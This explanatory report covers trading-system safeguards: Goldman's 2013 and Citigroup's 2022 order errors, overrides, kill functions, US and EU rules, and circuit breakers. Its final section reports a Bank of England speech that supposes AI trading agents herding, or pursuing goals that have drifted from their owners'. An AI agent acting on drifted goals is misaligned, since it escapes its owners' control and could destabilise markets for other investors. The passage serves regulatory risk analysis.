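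The other was a set of circuit breakers that shut off outgoing option orders when messages left too quickly. They did not depend on an estimate of an option's value, and a burst of thousands of orders triggered them. SEC Actions reported that an employee then lifted them, and that Goldman's control staff kept lifting them throughout the early session and for two minutes after the open.

The employee belonged to a unit called Mission Control, which monitored the bank's trading systems. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports the SEC's explanation that he believed he had the authority and that no one objected. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) adds that Goldman had switched to the new system the day before without notifying Mission Control, and that the employee did not get authorization from the options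 traders. The SEC also found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policies on the circuit breakers and the employees responsible for them did not fully understand them.

The employee knew of no change to the system, so he had little reason to suspect it. Many busy trading systems occasionally trip rate limits, and he may well have taken this for another false alarm. But he could have asked the options desk whether it meant to send thousands of orders at $1 each. He could infer nothing from his colleagues' silence, since they may not have known that he was lifting the blocks or what the blocks were stopping.

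Unlike Knight, Goldman sent its orders before regular trading began, so for most of that hour they could do no damage and stopping them would have cost almost nothing. The firm noticed in time to halt the creation of new orders and begin cancelling the old ones before the open, but it did not finish. About 1.5 million contracts, representing 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the opening. It is unclear why staff were still lifting blocks at that stage. They may have had to do so to withdraw the bad orders, if a block on outgoing messages also holds back cancellations.

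Goldman lost $38 million (about $25 per contract traded) and might have lost $500 million (about $333 per contract) if the exchanges had not cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on clear errors. Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013) cites an unnamed source who said that two options platforms run by NYSE's parent company had cancelled roughly 80% of the erroneous contracts on them. Knight, which had traded mostly at believable prices, got relief in only six stocks. Goldman's loss is a poor guide to how well its own controls worked, because its orders were so badly priced that the exchanges could undo the trades under their rules.

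Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also faulted the firm's control on its capital limit, which played no part in the accident. Goldman calculated only every 30 minutes how much of the limit it had used, compared with the 45 minutes that Knight's entire accident lasted. Nothing automatically shut off orders if the firm went over the limit.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

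A trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion. Two British regulators published decisions on the case. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in markets, describes what happened to the basket almost minute by minute. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms, also covers earlier warnings and incidents.

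A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index. Taking the other side would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so the trader set out to sell some shares as a hedge. The spreadsheet tool that could have built the basket was unavailable that morning, and the trader entered the trade directly into the order system, PTE. One field on the screen took the value of the basket in money, and another took the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the second:

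58 million units × $7,684 a unit ≈ $446 billion

The FCA gives the value of the resulting basket as $444 billion, made up of orders in 349 stocks across 13 countries.

The trader checked the size of the basket, but the field they looked at depended on an outside price feed that was down. PTE used −1 in place of the missing price, multiplied 58 million by it, and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Several other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

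Everbright's funds check failed in the same way. In both cases, a program that had no price substituted an impossible number and continued without reporting an error. A fail-closed design would not have shown or approved a value without a real price.

At 08:56, PTE displayed a single pop-up with 711 warnings. Some concerned hard blocks, which an individual trader cannot override, and the rest concerned soft blocks, which a trader can. Only 18 lines were visible at a time, so reading them all required scrolling through 40 screens. The pop-up had two buttons, one to cancel everything and one to override the soft warnings. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down.

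The most useful warning was about the whole basket, which exceeded a soft limit of $100 million. Because of the same lack of market data, the warning showed only a message that the basket's value could not be found. A final confirmation box then showed about $196 billion, the amount left after the hard blocks, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
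| Refused by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader overrode the warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected on reaching the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Began trading, then suspended automatically | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what reached the algorithm, largely because the trader had picked an algorithm that spreads an order over the day in line with the usual volume of trading. Nobody had designed this feature as a safety device, but it gave the controls far more time to act than an immediate sale would have. Even so, a broad index of European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

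The orders ran for 13 minutes and 50 seconds, from 08:56:40 to 09:10:30. Detection took more than ten of those minutes. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen, expecting to see that the firm was $1.075 billion long (exposed to a fall in prices). It showed the firm $800 million short, and the figure was growing rapidly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and cancelled the basket after several attempts, about three and a half minutes after opening the risk screen. At Knight, detection took less time than stopping the orders. The Citigroup trader knew at once which orders were wrong and could withdraw them without stopping anyone else's business, so there was very little to decide.

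Other people should have noticed sooner. The desk that normally watched these orders was short-staffed and, because of leave, had handed its duties at 08:48 to a team that usually looked after outside clients. That team received 284 alerts about very large orders, and more alerts as the algorithm suspended most of those orders. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it phoned other desks and read the newswires to find the cause. A second monitoring group's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The group emailed the covering team at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply and tried again four hours later.

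The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, after discounts for settling.

### What a hard refusal does well and badly

Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders without anyone having to understand what had gone wrong, but the firm had set the limits too high to catch an ordinary slip. A hard block stops good trades as well as bad ones, so firms tend to set it above the largest legitimate trade they can imagine, and any error below that level passes. PTE refused an order in a single stock only if it exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The dollar limit was some 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, which was about $166,000.

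Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the size of a whole basket. The New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, and the FCA found that the same limit would have cancelled every order. Another hard block, on orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume, would also have cancelled them all, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the trading algorithms. Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup had added both controls to the London desk's orders and cut the single-stock limit to $250 million. Soft warnings at lower levels are still needed for errors such as a $3.9 billion basket, which would pass the $4 billion limit despite being 67 times what the trader intended.

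Rejecting an order can also cause a loss, as it had at Citigroup in May 2018. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a client wanted to move a holding of about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. Both orders exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million, so the exchange rejected them. Staff saw the rejected purchase first and had no indication that it was linked to a sale. They split it into two smaller orders and got one of them, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. Without the sale to offset it, the purchase pushed the price up. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

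### Why people dismiss warnings

The FCA blamed the design of Citigroup's pop-up, which was plainly bad because a trader could dismiss its list of 711 items without reading it. But the layout cannot fully explain the error, since the trader also approved the final confirmation, which was short and stated the total. By then the trader had already seen the number 58,000,000 on the screen and presumably considered the size settled.

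Habit probably mattered too. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a warning about price limits and sent a basket of orders with limits that should not have been there, causing a minor loss. The trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data. Someone who often sees a warning and finds nothing wrong each time will reasonably come to treat it as a step in placing an order.

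Records of overrides would have shown how often this happened. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate, and warned that mistaken orders might reach the market as a result. If traders override a warning 99 times in 100, the firm has either set the limit too low or taught its staff to ignore the warning, and it has to review the overrides to find out which.

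### Blocks that staff can lift

An automatic block that staff can lift falls between the other two. It stops orders first, and a person then decides whether to release them. With a warning, the trader has to make that decision while trying to finish a task, whereas this kind of block gives people time to find out what happened.

Goldman and Citigroup both had controls that stopped orders when messages went out too fast. Goldman's staff kept releasing the stopped orders. Citigroup's algorithm suspended at least 226 orders, which seem to have stayed suspended. Citigroup's staff could also have released them, but the team on duty had not connected the alerts with the falling market. The team's inattention delayed discovery of the error, but it also meant that nobody overrode a working control.

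Staff can weaken a block without lifting it. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, Citigroup raised the threshold at which a control suspended trading in a stock from a 5% price move to 15%. This was sensible at the time, because the old setting would have stopped many proper orders. But nobody reviewed the new setting for more than two years, and on 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders. On another Citigroup system, which quoted prices to clients, traders could change a limit on trade size themselves, although the firm called it a hard limit. In roughly a year they made about 985 changes without the required approval, which they did not know they needed.

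In January 2021 Citigroup's technicians disabled some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also disabled a check for duplicate orders and others on volume and price. Four months later the router began sending orders in one stock at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's support staff sought approval and had cancelled the parent order by 14:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders, about half an hour's worth at that rate. The monitoring teams had not noticed because their alert would have come from the disabled check. As with Power Peg, the missing safeguard went undetected until it was needed.

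### Should staff be able to override?

Overrides are useful because controls produce false alarms, particularly in volatile markets, when a firm may most need to trade. Many orders are also hedges, so refusing them leaves the firm with more risk. The $444 billion basket began as a hedge. If a hard block had wrongly refused the intended sale of $58 million, and the market had fallen 0.5% before somebody could approve it, the delay would have cost $290,000. Citigroup would have needed about 165 such delays to lose $48 million. On the full exposure of $1.075 billion, the same fall would cost about $5.4 million, so nine delays would be enough. A firm therefore has good reason to want an override for large hedges.

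A person who has made an error is badly placed to judge it. The Citigroup trader chose to proceed three times, at the order screen, the pop-up and the final confirmation, each time believing the basket was worth $58 million. A fourth warning would probably have met the same response. Wrongly approving a trade can also lose far more money than refusing one. A refusal costs whatever the market moves in the meantime, while a wrongly approved trade can be thousands of times larger than intended.

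The stronger argument is therefore for keeping overrides but not letting the person placing the order use them. If a colleague could approve a refused trade within a minute or two, most of the cost of delay would disappear, because broad markets seldom move half a percent in that time. The colleague would also see the $196 billion figure without having just seen 58,000,000. But a second person can catch a mistake only if they know what the orders are for. At Goldman, a separate unit already controlled the blocks, and the errors still got through.

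## The kill functions that trading rules require

A kill function cancels orders that are already in the market, so it matters most when pre-trade controls, which act before an order leaves the firm, have let a bad order through. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel one mistaken basket of orders. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their orders immediately. The main US rule does not mention a kill switch, but the SEC has interpreted it to require something close to one.

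### What happens when someone uses it

An order waiting on the exchange to trade is called a resting order. A firm with a runaway program may have thousands of these while the program is still sending more. To stop it completely, staff block new orders, cancel the resting ones and, if necessary, cut the connection to the exchange.

The sequence matters because if staff cancel orders first, the algorithm may detect the cancellations and replace the orders almost at once. If staff cut the connection first, they can no longer send cancellations, and the old orders stay on the exchange, where anyone can trade against them. A few trades will still occur even in the right sequence, because an order can trade while the message cancelling it is on its way. The firm knows its true position only when the exchange has confirmed the outcome of every order.

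Other safeguards can interfere with a kill function. A limit on the number of messages a firm sends often counts cancellations as well as new orders, so cancelling 5,000 orders one by one may trip the limit. Many exchanges avoid this by accepting a single message that cancels all the orders.

The stop can cover one trader, one algorithm, one customer or the whole firm. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page for trading software, describes a screen on which a broker can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can limit the cancellation to buy orders or sell orders. A narrow stop interrupts less trading than a broad one, but it works only if every order has a label showing its source. CQG's screen also includes a confirmation step, which takes a few seconds but could catch a wrong selection before it cancels the orders of a customer who has done nothing wrong.

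### Firm, broker or exchange

Many trading firms reach the exchange through a broker, so there are three places to put a switch.

| Location | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The trading firm | Any trader or algorithm, on every market | May fail along with the firm's own systems |
| Its broker | Everything the firm sends through that broker | Cannot stop orders sent through another broker |
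| The exchange | Everything the firm sends to that exchange, even if the firm has lost control | Cannot stop orders on other exchanges |

A firm's own switch is the most precise, and the exchange's depends least on the software that has gone wrong. Because the switches have different weaknesses, there is a good case for having all three, as long as nobody neglects their own because someone else has one.

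### Cancel-on-disconnect

When a firm's connection fails, its resting orders stay on the exchange at prices that soon go out of date, and the firm cannot withdraw them. Many exchanges therefore offer cancel-on-disconnect. The firm's and the exchange's computers send each other short messages, called heartbeats, when they have nothing else to send. If no message arrives for a set time, the exchange treats the connection as lost and cancels the orders sent over it.

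Suppose heartbeats are due every second and the exchange waits three seconds. If the line fails at 10:00:00, the exchange cancels the orders at about 10:00:03. Staff who cannot stop a program any other way can get the same result by unplugging the network cable, as long as the program cannot reconnect over another line.

Cancel-on-disconnect protects against a lost connection but does not detect bad orders. A runaway program normally stays connected, so someone still has to notice the fault and disconnect the program. The function may also leave in place any orders the firm marked to stay open for several days. Even a brief network fault will trigger it, and the firm then loses its place in the queue at each price.

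### A market maker stopped halfway through a hedge

Cancelling orders does not undo trades that have already happened. Suppose a customer sells a market maker 100,000 shares of an index fund at $50 each, for a total of $5 million. The market maker expects to earn a cent a share, or $1,000. To avoid betting on the market, it starts selling 100 futures contracts on the same index, each worth $50,000, as a hedge. After it has sold 50, someone uses the kill function, which cancels the remaining orders and leaves half of the $5 million position unhedged.

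The firm now holds $5 million of fund shares against $2.5 million of futures. If the index falls by 1%, the shares lose $50,000 and the futures gain $25,000. The net loss of $25,000 equals the expected profit on 25 such trades. A 1% rise would earn the firm the same amount, but the firm never intended to bet on the index's direction.

A partial stop can leave the firm worse off. If the futures exchange blocks the firm while its quotes on the stock exchange stay live, a second customer can sell it another 100,000 shares.

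| | Fund shares held | Futures sold | Unhedged | Loss if the index falls 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge completed | $5 million | $5 million | none | none |
| Everything stopped halfway | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $25,000 |
| Only the futures orders stopped | $10 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | $75,000 |

If the fault is in the quoting program, it is better to stop the quotes and let the hedge finish. A system can have a mode that accepts only orders that shrink an existing position, but this mode needs an accurate figure for the position. Knight's monitoring screen fell behind on the morning of its accident, so a mode that relied on that screen would have used outdated figures.

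### The US rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers send orders under the broker's own identifier. According to the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), there had been reports for several years that some brokers let these customers trade without adequate limits.

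The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that automatically reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of bounds, either singly or over a short period, or because they seem to be duplicates. The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them.

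At least once a year the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. *Market Access Rule*, a page from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, describes periodic testing as the basis for this certificate. Knight, the first firm the SEC charged under the rule, had a certificate, but WilmerHale reported that the SEC objected to its wording because it stated that Knight had "processes" for complying, not that its controls complied. Better wording would not have made the certificate reliable, because Knight's reviewers had not looked for missing controls.

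The rule covers orders on their way to the market, and its text does not require brokers to cancel orders that have already arrived. The SEC nevertheless charged Knight with lacking controls to halt a system when it behaved abnormally. US brokers therefore have good reason to build a kill function, but no legal definition of one. The SEC's staff later published *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the staff's views and does not have the force of a rule.

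### What trading firms told the Chicago Fed

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 people from trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearinghouses and technology vendors about their controls. The results, published two months after Knight's accident, are now dated, but they explain why regulators wanted more than one layer of protection.

Runaway algorithms were more common than the researchers had expected. Every exchange, two of the four clearing brokers, and two-thirds of the firms trading their own money had experienced at least one. The researchers found no clear pattern in the causes. One firm had experienced two, and the second came from a bug introduced while fixing the code behind the first.

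Speed was the usual reason for weak controls. Most of the firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, because each check delays an order. A few said they launched new strategies by adjusting old code and putting it into live use within minutes. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks, although some exchanges had designed checks that would not stop every bad order before it traded.

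Sometimes nobody could see a firm's whole exposure. A firm might trade on several exchanges and settle through several brokers, each of which saw only part of its position. Some exchanges sent out records of completed trades within microseconds, and others at the end of the day. One exchange said it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply but not one that built up a position slowly.

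The interviews covered a small group and relied on what people chose to admit, so the proportions are only a rough guide. Underreporting seems more likely than exaggeration. For a case like Knight's, the Chicago Fed suggested a kill switch at one or more levels, along with limits on order rates, positions and losses. It also wanted every firm in the chain to have its own controls.

### What European firms must be able to do

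The EU's rules for firms are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6. Article 12 requires a firm to be able, in an emergency, to immediately cancel any or all of its resting orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, a legal database entry, dates the current version from 3 January 2018. The UK kept the same wording after it left the EU.

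The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm with several trading systems does not have to join them together and may use a mixture of switches and procedures. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders, or any chosen subset, immediately. ESMA also recommended gradual procedures to limit disorder in the market, which is slightly at odds with the requirement for immediate withdrawal. A sensible reading is that the firm needs to be able to cancel everything immediately, and also needs a plan for cancelling less.

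Article 12 covers only cancellation. The steps that prevent a faulty program from sending replacement orders are in other articles. Firms need arrangements to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder, a written policy on when to use the kill function, and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. A firm with a written policy has already decided much of what Knight's staff had to decide while the router was running.

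RTS 6 also requires an automatic stop that would have suited Knight's fault well. Once a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times, the system has to disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. With a limit of 100 executions on each of Knight's 212 parent orders, at about 100 shares a time, the total would have been:

212 orders × 100 executions × 100 shares = 2.12 million shares

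Knight traded 397 million shares, so the limit would have prevented more than 99% of that volume. This result depends on what counts as a repetition, which RTS 6 leaves the firm to define.

A firm may send an order its controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it. Citigroup's London desk lacked a similar separation of roles in 2022, although it is debatable whether a warning that a trader can click away counts as a block in this sense.

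To detect problems, both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor the trading. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and exchanges must always be able to reach the staff who monitor the trading. Citigroup was already subject to these duties in 2021, when the exchange noticed duplicate orders from Citigroup's router before Citigroup's staff did.

Each year a firm must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. This is useful because a cancellation command may get stuck behind the messages it is supposed to stop. But the tests must not affect live trading, so a firm could pass them every year without ever using the kill function on its live systems. The firm must also test its plans for business disruption each year, which include its policy on using the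 kill function.

A broker that gives clients direct market access must check their orders separately from any checks the clients run, and must be able to stop the orders. Only the broker may change the limits its checks use.

### The exchange's switch and its critics

The idea of requiring kill switches predates Knight's accident. *Insight* (2012), a news report on the SEC's slow response to high-speed trading, says the Chicago Fed recommended it in March 2010. By October 2012 the SEC was preparing to discuss whether to require trading firms and exchanges to install them.

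Exchanges have reason to be wary of false triggers. A sudden burst of orders may be a legitimate hedge, and cutting off the firm would cost it business and leave other investors with one fewer market maker. An exchange can reduce this risk by setting the limit high and warning the firm as it gets close. Even frequent false alarms could cost less than one accident. At its 2011 revenue, Knight could have lost one trading day a year to them for about 80 years before the cost matched its 2012 loss. A harder problem is that volatile prices could push several market makers over their limits together. Cutting them all off would remove buyers and sellers just when the market needed them, so an exchange has good reason to want a person to review the situation before an automatic limit takes effect.

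An exchange may face a claim for losses if it wrongly shuts out a member, but the damage may grow if it waits. By one account, NYSE called Knight several times before acting. The European rules reduce this problem by specifying who has authority. In the FCA's copy of the UK version, *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* lets an exchange suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the regulator, the clearing firm that guarantees the member's trades or, in some cases, the clearinghouse.

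Article 18 also requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's resting orders in three circumstances: when the member asks because it cannot delete them itself, when there are erroneous duplicates, and after a suspension by the exchange or the regulator. Heavy losses alone are not one of these circumstances, so in a case like Knight's an exchange might have to suspend the firm before cancelling its orders. Exchanges must publish their policies on suspension and cancellation, but can keep the exact settings of some controls private. A related article, in *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues*, makes a policy on using the kill function part of the conditions for membership.

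The objection about stranded positions is the strongest, because an exchange sees only its own market and may unknowingly stop a hedge halfway. In the invented example above, this tripled the firm's exposure. The firm may be able to finish the hedge on another exchange or through another broker, which is why RTS 6 requires an alternative way to manage positions. The objection is weak for a firm in Knight's state, because Knight's unwanted positions were growing fast and were not hedging anything. It is much stronger when the fault is small or the exchange is guessing. An exchange should therefore have the switch but use it mainly when the firm cannot or will not use its own.

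### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

Recent European guidance leaves the basic duty unchanged, but regulators have become more specific about how firms should maintain their controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, followed a joint exercise that ESMA and national regulators began after Citigroup's basket set off the Nordic flash crash of 2022. They found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading but that practices often differed and were "not always robust".

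ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill switch logic, limits or alert triggers, or after retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent or help.

Under the briefing, a router that only chooses where to send an order does not count as algorithmic trading, but one that splits orders into smaller pieces does. Knight's router split orders this way. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones.

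The law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026) reports that the FCA proposes to move parts of the exchange rules into its Handbook. The consultation, *CP26/30* (2026), closes on 16 October 2026.

### What the FCA found at ten firms

The best recent evidence on practice is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The regulator examined ten firms of various sizes that trade with their own money. It read their latest RTS 6 self-assessments and supporting documents, asked for data and followed up some points in meetings.

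All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. This is better than what the Chicago Fed heard in 2012, although the firms and methods were different. The FCA also found that self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018.

The weaknesses were mostly in how firms assigned responsibility. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand the controls well. Some policies were out of date. Most firms kept complete lists of their algorithms, but some lists did not show who was approved to operate each one. In an emergency, somebody has to find the right algorithm and know who may stop it, and unclear ownership delays that decision.

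The published review contains no finding on kill functions, although they were within its scope because the FCA considered whether each firm had addressed every part of RTS 6. The FCA may have found nothing worth reporting, but the review relied largely on documents and interviews, which may not reveal that a switch with an excellent written policy does not work. In its answer to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA disclosed that it had used attestations with two of the ten firms. An attestation is a firm's formal assurance that it meets a requirement or will do so. As of September 2025, the FCA had sent no further data requests.

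## Stopping a whole market: price halts and AI trading agents

A kill function stops one participant. It helps little when many firms sell at once and each stays within its own limits, because no single firm has made an error. In that case, exchanges halt trading for everyone, usually after a price has moved by a set percentage. In 2026 the Bank of England began asking whether markets in which AI programs trade by themselves would need a further safeguard.

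### How price halts work

The US has one circuit breaker for the whole stock market and another for individual shares. The market-wide one compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its close on the previous day. If the index had closed at 5,000, the thresholds would be:

| Level | Fall from previous close | Index value | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
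| 2 | 13% | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20% | 4,000 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. All US stock exchanges stop together, so traders cannot move their selling to another exchange.

The single-stock rule, called limit up-limit down, sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the best offer to sell drops to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, the share's home exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes.

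Because the band follows the price, this rule catches sudden moves but misses slow ones. A share falling by 1% a minute is only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could lose over a fifth of its value in 25 minutes without triggering a pause. The market-wide rule measures from a fixed point, so it would catch a slow fall, but only if most of the market fell too.

### Five seconds in Chicago, 6 May 2010

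The shortest well-known halt took place in Chicago on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, in S&P 500 futures. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures.

At 2:32 p.m. a large fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and were soon passing them back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading kept volume high, which made the program sell faster even though few buyers were holding on to the contracts.

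The exchange's Stop Logic function paused trading at 2:45:28. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price down to the next order. The function estimated whether the waiting orders would carry the price outside a set range, so it paused trading in response to a predicted fall.

Trading resumed five seconds later, prices steadied, and the futures began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the pause cannot have worked by removing the seller. It more probably gave buyers time to notice the low price and place orders. One episode cannot show whether the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have come back at about that price anyway.

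Many individual shares kept falling despite the pause. Numerous firms had set their automated systems to stop trading when prices moved sharply. This was prudent for each firm, but as the systems stopped, the market was left with hardly any buyers. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The limit up-limit down rule was a response to this.

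### China, January 2016

China's market-wide circuit breaker was in force for four trading days. It tracked the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move in either direction halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index had fallen 5% by soon after 13:10, which halted trading. Within about six minutes of trading resuming, the index was down 7% and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42. Trading resumed at 9:57, and two minutes later the market closed for the day again, after less than 15 minutes of trading in total. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule, saying its harms had outweighed its benefits.

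The thresholds were badly spaced. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop everyone from trading for the rest of the day, whereas in the US the next threshold is six points away and triggers only another 15-minute halt. The CSI 300 had also moved by more than 5% on several days in the summer of 2015, so a fall that size was within its normal range for a bad period.

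The rule probably made the two closures come faster, but investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shanghai's main index fell by more than 5% again on 11 January, when no circuit breaker was in force.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The Chinese regulator's explanation was the magnet effect, the idea that traders sell faster as a halt approaches because they fear being unable to sell during it. Suppose that selling now instead of later costs a trader 0.3% in a worse price, and that being caught in a halt would cost 2%. Selling early makes sense if

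probability of a halt × 2% > 0.3%

which means a probability above 15%. Each early sale also pushes the price closer to the threshold. This raises the probability for everyone else, and some traders who were content to wait at 10% will now sell.

Subrahmanyam (1994) formalized this argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. In his model, some traders can choose when to trade, and they trade earlier if a halt is likely enough. This makes prices vary more and the market more likely to reach the threshold, the opposite of the rule's purpose.

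Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached a similar result with a different model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, optimists borrow to hold extra shares, and pessimists lend to them. The optimists cannot cut their holdings if bad news arrives during a halt, so they want to repay their loans before the halt starts. The pessimists must then hold the shares, which they will do only at a lower price. As the market nears the threshold, prices begin to reflect this and become more volatile. The researchers also found that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to speculate on mistaken beliefs or to share risk.

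Tests of the magnet effect agree less than the theories do. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that traders on the New York Stock Exchange sped up before the halt on 27 October 1997, when an earlier version of the US rule halted trading and then closed the market. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices in Taiwan accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit, even though fear of being trapped should matter most when prices fall. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a short auction follows when a share reaches its limit.

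Part of the difficulty is that any market that reaches a 7% threshold was already falling fast. Researchers have to compare that fall with an equally steep one in a market with no threshold nearby, and such falls are rare. The rules also differ between markets. Spain's auction let people trade within minutes, so they had little reason to rush, whereas China's second threshold kept them from trading until the next day.

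US experience in March 2020 fits this reading. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days that month, triggering a halt each time, but the fall did not reach 13% on any of those days. Exchanges and trading firms that reviewed the halts concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. A badly designed halt therefore risks a magnet effect, but the evidence does not show that every halt has one. Pauses also do not always calm trading. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* that pauses in individual Nasdaq shares tended to break a price trend, but that prices then became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

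### The Bank of England's question

These halts already apply to orders from AI programs, since a price threshold works the same way whoever is selling. The Bank of England has been looking at whether this is enough for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions with little or no human help. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank told the committee that it was running simulations and working with other authorities on how agents might affect trading.

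The fullest statement is *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech given on 30 June by Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. She warned that agents that respond in the same way to the same trigger could make a volatile market worse. She saw more danger if their goals had drifted from those their owners gave them, or from the public interest.

For example, suppose 20 firms each have an agent that may sell up to $50 million of bonds without approval. If the agents sell on different days, prices hardly move. If they all interpret the same news item the same way, they sell $1 billion within seconds. Every order passes its own firm's pre-trade controls, and no firm has a reason to use its kill switch.

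Shared suppliers make this more plausible. The three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported in a survey by the Bank and the FCA, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The figure shows a common dependency but doesn't measure agents' tendency to herd, since two agents built on the same model may still act differently if their owners give them different instructions, data and limits.

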